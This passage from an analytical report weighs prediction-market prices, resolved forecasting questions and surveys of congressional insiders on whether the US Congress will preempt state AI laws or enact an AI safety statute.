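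The question covers more than a sweeping bar or a narrow ceiling, so its price should be at least as high as the combined chance of those two outcomes. A law that penalizes states for regulating AI counts even if it doesn't stop them, so the Senate's 2025 grant condition would have qualified. A very narrow clause would also count, such as one in a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that shields developers from state law in a few circumstances. Executive orders and implied preemption don't count.

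Much of the fall from 38% to 24% reflects the shorter time Congress had left to act. If the daily chance of Congress acting stayed constant, a 38% chance over 405 days would become 1 − 0.62^(285/405), or 29%, with 285 days left. Only the remaining five points suggest that traders had become more pessimistic about Congress.

The same method turns March's 24% into 2.7% on 6 December, with 28 days left. The true figure could be higher because of December's must-pass bills, or lower because of the Democrats' victory, which the March traders couldn't foresee.

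### Questions with later deadlines

Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* looks well suited to estimating the odds of a narrow federal ceiling on state AI laws. It resolves yes only if a federal statute on AI safety, transparency or incident reporting overrides major parts of California's frontier AI law. A moratorium on state AI laws alone probably wouldn't count, because the statute itself has to regulate AI.

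Manifold's price of 50% in April 2026 is meaningless as a forecast. The price was the same in October 2025, and only one person had traded. That trader bet Ṁ20 on No because the question's description gave the wrong deadline, then sold the stake after the question's creator admitted the mistake.

Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* is the closest question to a sweeping ban on state AI laws, and it runs to the end of 2029. Its five traders put the probability at 34% in December 2025. That is nearly twice the 18% base rate for preemption of any breadth by January 2031, but the question can also resolve Yes without a statute. A court ruling that state AI regulation is broadly unconstitutional could count, as could the executive branch withholding enough money from states that regulate.

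The rules on funding are also confusing. A condition on federal grants counts only if it puts more than $10 billion at stake, yet the market's creator intended to count the final version of the 2025 Senate proposal, which covered only $500 million. Traders may therefore disagree about what they are betting on as well as how likely it is.

### Questions about AI regulation in general

Traders have bet real money on whether Congress will regulate AI, which is a different question from whether it will stop states from doing so. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* pays out if a federal law bans certain AI systems, limits their training or use, or requires human oversight. A federal ban on one use of AI would count even if it left every state law in place, but a law that only imposed a moratorium on state AI laws would not.

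The prediction market price for the U.S. enacting an AI safety bill before 2027 was about 30% in mid-May 2026. It fell to 13% by 30 May (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*) and to 9% by 3 June (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*).

Kalshi, the other large US market, has a similar question with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a price of 32% in mid-March, and ClearMarket shows 17% on 3 June. Kalshi's rules also cover restrictions on exporting AI products or on Americans' use of foreign ones, so the market would pay out on a law against Chinese chatbots even if that law didn't affect state law. These broader rules may explain part of the gap between Kalshi's 17% and Polymarket's 9%. Both prices date from the day before Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to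 regulate AI* (2026) described the Obernolte–Trahan draft, so neither reflects it.

The largest group of forecasters is on Metaculus, where people don't bet money. In late July, 820 of them gave a combined 21% chance of a yes on *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. The statute or order must put at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI. An executive order would be enough, so the 21% is a poor guide to Congress. But because the FRONTIER Act would also count, the forecast is a rough upper limit on the chance that it or any other AI safety bill becomes law in 2026.

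No market question closely matches a floor-only statute. The nearest is Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, which also runs to 3 January 2027. In April 2025, traders gave a 48% chance to a law that sorts AI uses into risk categories with different rules, and 13% to restrictions on models above a certain size. Either law could also have preempted the states, so these prices don't isolate the chance of a floor-only statute.

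| Question | Deadline | Price or forecast | Participants | Match with the four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: any AI preemption | 3 January 2027 | 38% in November 2025, 24% in March 2026 | 6, then 13 | Sweeping bar and narrow ceiling combined, plus grant conditions |
| Manifold: SB 53 preempted | November 2028 | 50% in October 2025 and April 2026 | 1 | Close to a narrow ceiling, but no real price |
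| Manifold: near-total moratorium | End of 2029 | 34% in December 2025 | 5 | Sweeping bar, plus court rulings and funding cuts |
| Manifold: AI risk categories | 3 January 2027 | 48% in April 2025 | 18 on all options | Could be floor-only or preemptive |
| Polymarket: AI safety bill | 31 December 2026 | 30% in mid-May 2026, 9% on 3 June | 597 | Not comparable |
| Kalshi: AI regulation | 1 January 2027 | 32% in March 2026, 17% on 3 June | Not published | Not comparable |
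| Metaculus: safety statute or order | 31 December 2026 | 21% in July 2026 | 820 | Not comparable |

Some forecasting questions about state AI laws don't measure the chance that Congress will pass a preemption statute, because they concern the courts or the president. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) was about whether a judge would block any part of SB 53. Manifold's *SOAI#10*, which stood at 82% in April 2026, was about whether President Trump would issue an unconstitutional executive order against state AI laws.

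### The questions that have resolved

Five questions about 2025 have known outcomes, all of them No. Three were about the ten-year moratorium or its shorter versions. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, 61 people traded Ṁ120,000, far more than on any of the open preemption questions. One trader argued that Yes bettors had overlooked the limits on what a budget bill can contain, and that getting around those limits would amount to ending the filibuster. Another thought winning over some Democrats was more likely than that, but still unlikely. Both traders were right to be skeptical, but the provision failed because Republicans abandoned it.

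The other two moratorium questions are poor tests of foresight because their low forecasts came after the decisive Senate vote, when the outcome was easy to predict. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) ended with a crowd forecast of 3%, but the Senate had removed the provision six months before the deadline. Metaculus's *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened the day before the vote, and its 19 forecasters were at 0.1% afterwards.

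A better test is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which required binding federal rules specifically on AI by the end of 2025 for a yes. The combined forecast had fallen to 4% by the start of May and 1% by mid-July, and it finished at 1%. The fifth question was Polymarket's 2025 version of its safety bill question, which drew 499 traders, according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. Quiver Quantitative reported a price of 6% for Kalshi's 2025 version.

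This record can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If the five events had been independent and each had a 20% chance, there would still have been a 33% chance that none happened. They were also far from independent, because three depended on the same provision. The record rules out very high probabilities for 2025, but it can't show whether 2% or 15% was the better forecast.

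### Why the prices can mislead

Very small trades set some of these prices. Polymarket's safety bill price fell from 28% to 9% between mid-May and 3 June, while the total traded on it rose only from $98,173 to about $99,000. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* records a seven-point fall in one day alongside $151.51 of trading. On Kalshi, people had traded $31 in the day before 3 June and about $7,100 since the question opened. One person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved either price by several points.

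Kalshi lets each member hold up to $25,000 of this contract, so its rules aren't what keeps the amounts so low. Most traders are interested in other contracts. Sports account for 75–90% of Kalshi's volume and about half of Polymarket's, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Prediction Markets*.

Manifold also uses play money, so traders can enjoy being right and build a reputation, but they can't earn a living by correcting wrong prices. This matters less when dozens of people care about a question, as they did in July 2025, than when five do. Such prices can be unsettled, as with two Manifold versions of the Metaculus safety question. One stood at 37% in January 2026 with three traders, according to Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*. The other stood at 26% in May with 34 traders.

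Prices for unlikely events in the distant future also tend to be too high, because correcting them ties up money for years. Suppose preemption has a 2% chance but Yes shares cost 10 cents. A trader can buy No shares for 90 cents, and each is worth 98 cents on average, an expected gain of 8.9%. If the question resolves in a month, that is an excellent return. If it resolves in four years, the return is about 2% a year, which the trader could probably beat with a safe bond, so the price may stay at 10 cents. The same is true of mana, which a trader could use on quicker questions. This is one more reason to distrust the 34% for a moratorium before 2030.

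### What insiders and experts expected

Surveys of people who work in or around Congress avoid the problem of thin trading. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass by January 2027. The share was 18% among Republicans and 5% among Democrats. Of all the staff surveyed, 48% thought a farm bill was likely to pass, and 43% thought online protections for children were.

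The 11% is the share of staff who thought passage was likely, not the probability of passage. If every staff member had put the chance at 40%, none would have called it likely and the result would have been 0%. Lobbyists were somewhat more optimistic than staff. In January, 21% of the 173 who answered Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026) thought AI standards were likely to pass.

These insiders have been wrong about easier questions. In 2024, 61% of congressional staff told Punchbowl News that a farm bill was likely that year, but Congress only extended the old one. In March 2026, 82% of lobbyists told the outlet that Republicans would keep the Senate. So most of those asked about AI this year probably expected a different Congress from the one that meets in January.

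Named experts have mostly been pessimistic about a deal, but they have not given probabilities. In November 2025 Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators and that "the most likely outcome is that nothing will come of this opportunity". He also thought the attempt to include preemption in the defense bill was unlikely to succeed, and it failed within weeks. After the executive order that December, Bateman and Leicht (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws*, expected more attention to fall on Congress. They were correct, but Congress has not yet passed a law.

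The most optimistic forecast came from David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, who said that Congress could pass a version of the administration's framework within a few months. Sacks was also promoting the plan, so his forecast was partly an attempt to win support for it. Politico's *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026) found in April that few people agreed with him, and eight months later the doubters have been proved right.

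The bipartisan draft in June did not change the experts' basic view. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that a bipartisan compromise was necessary but not sufficient for preemption. In July, Bullock (2026) noted in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft's sponsors did not seem to have their party leaders' support. Smith and colleagues took a more hopeful view after the midterms but gave no probability or date.
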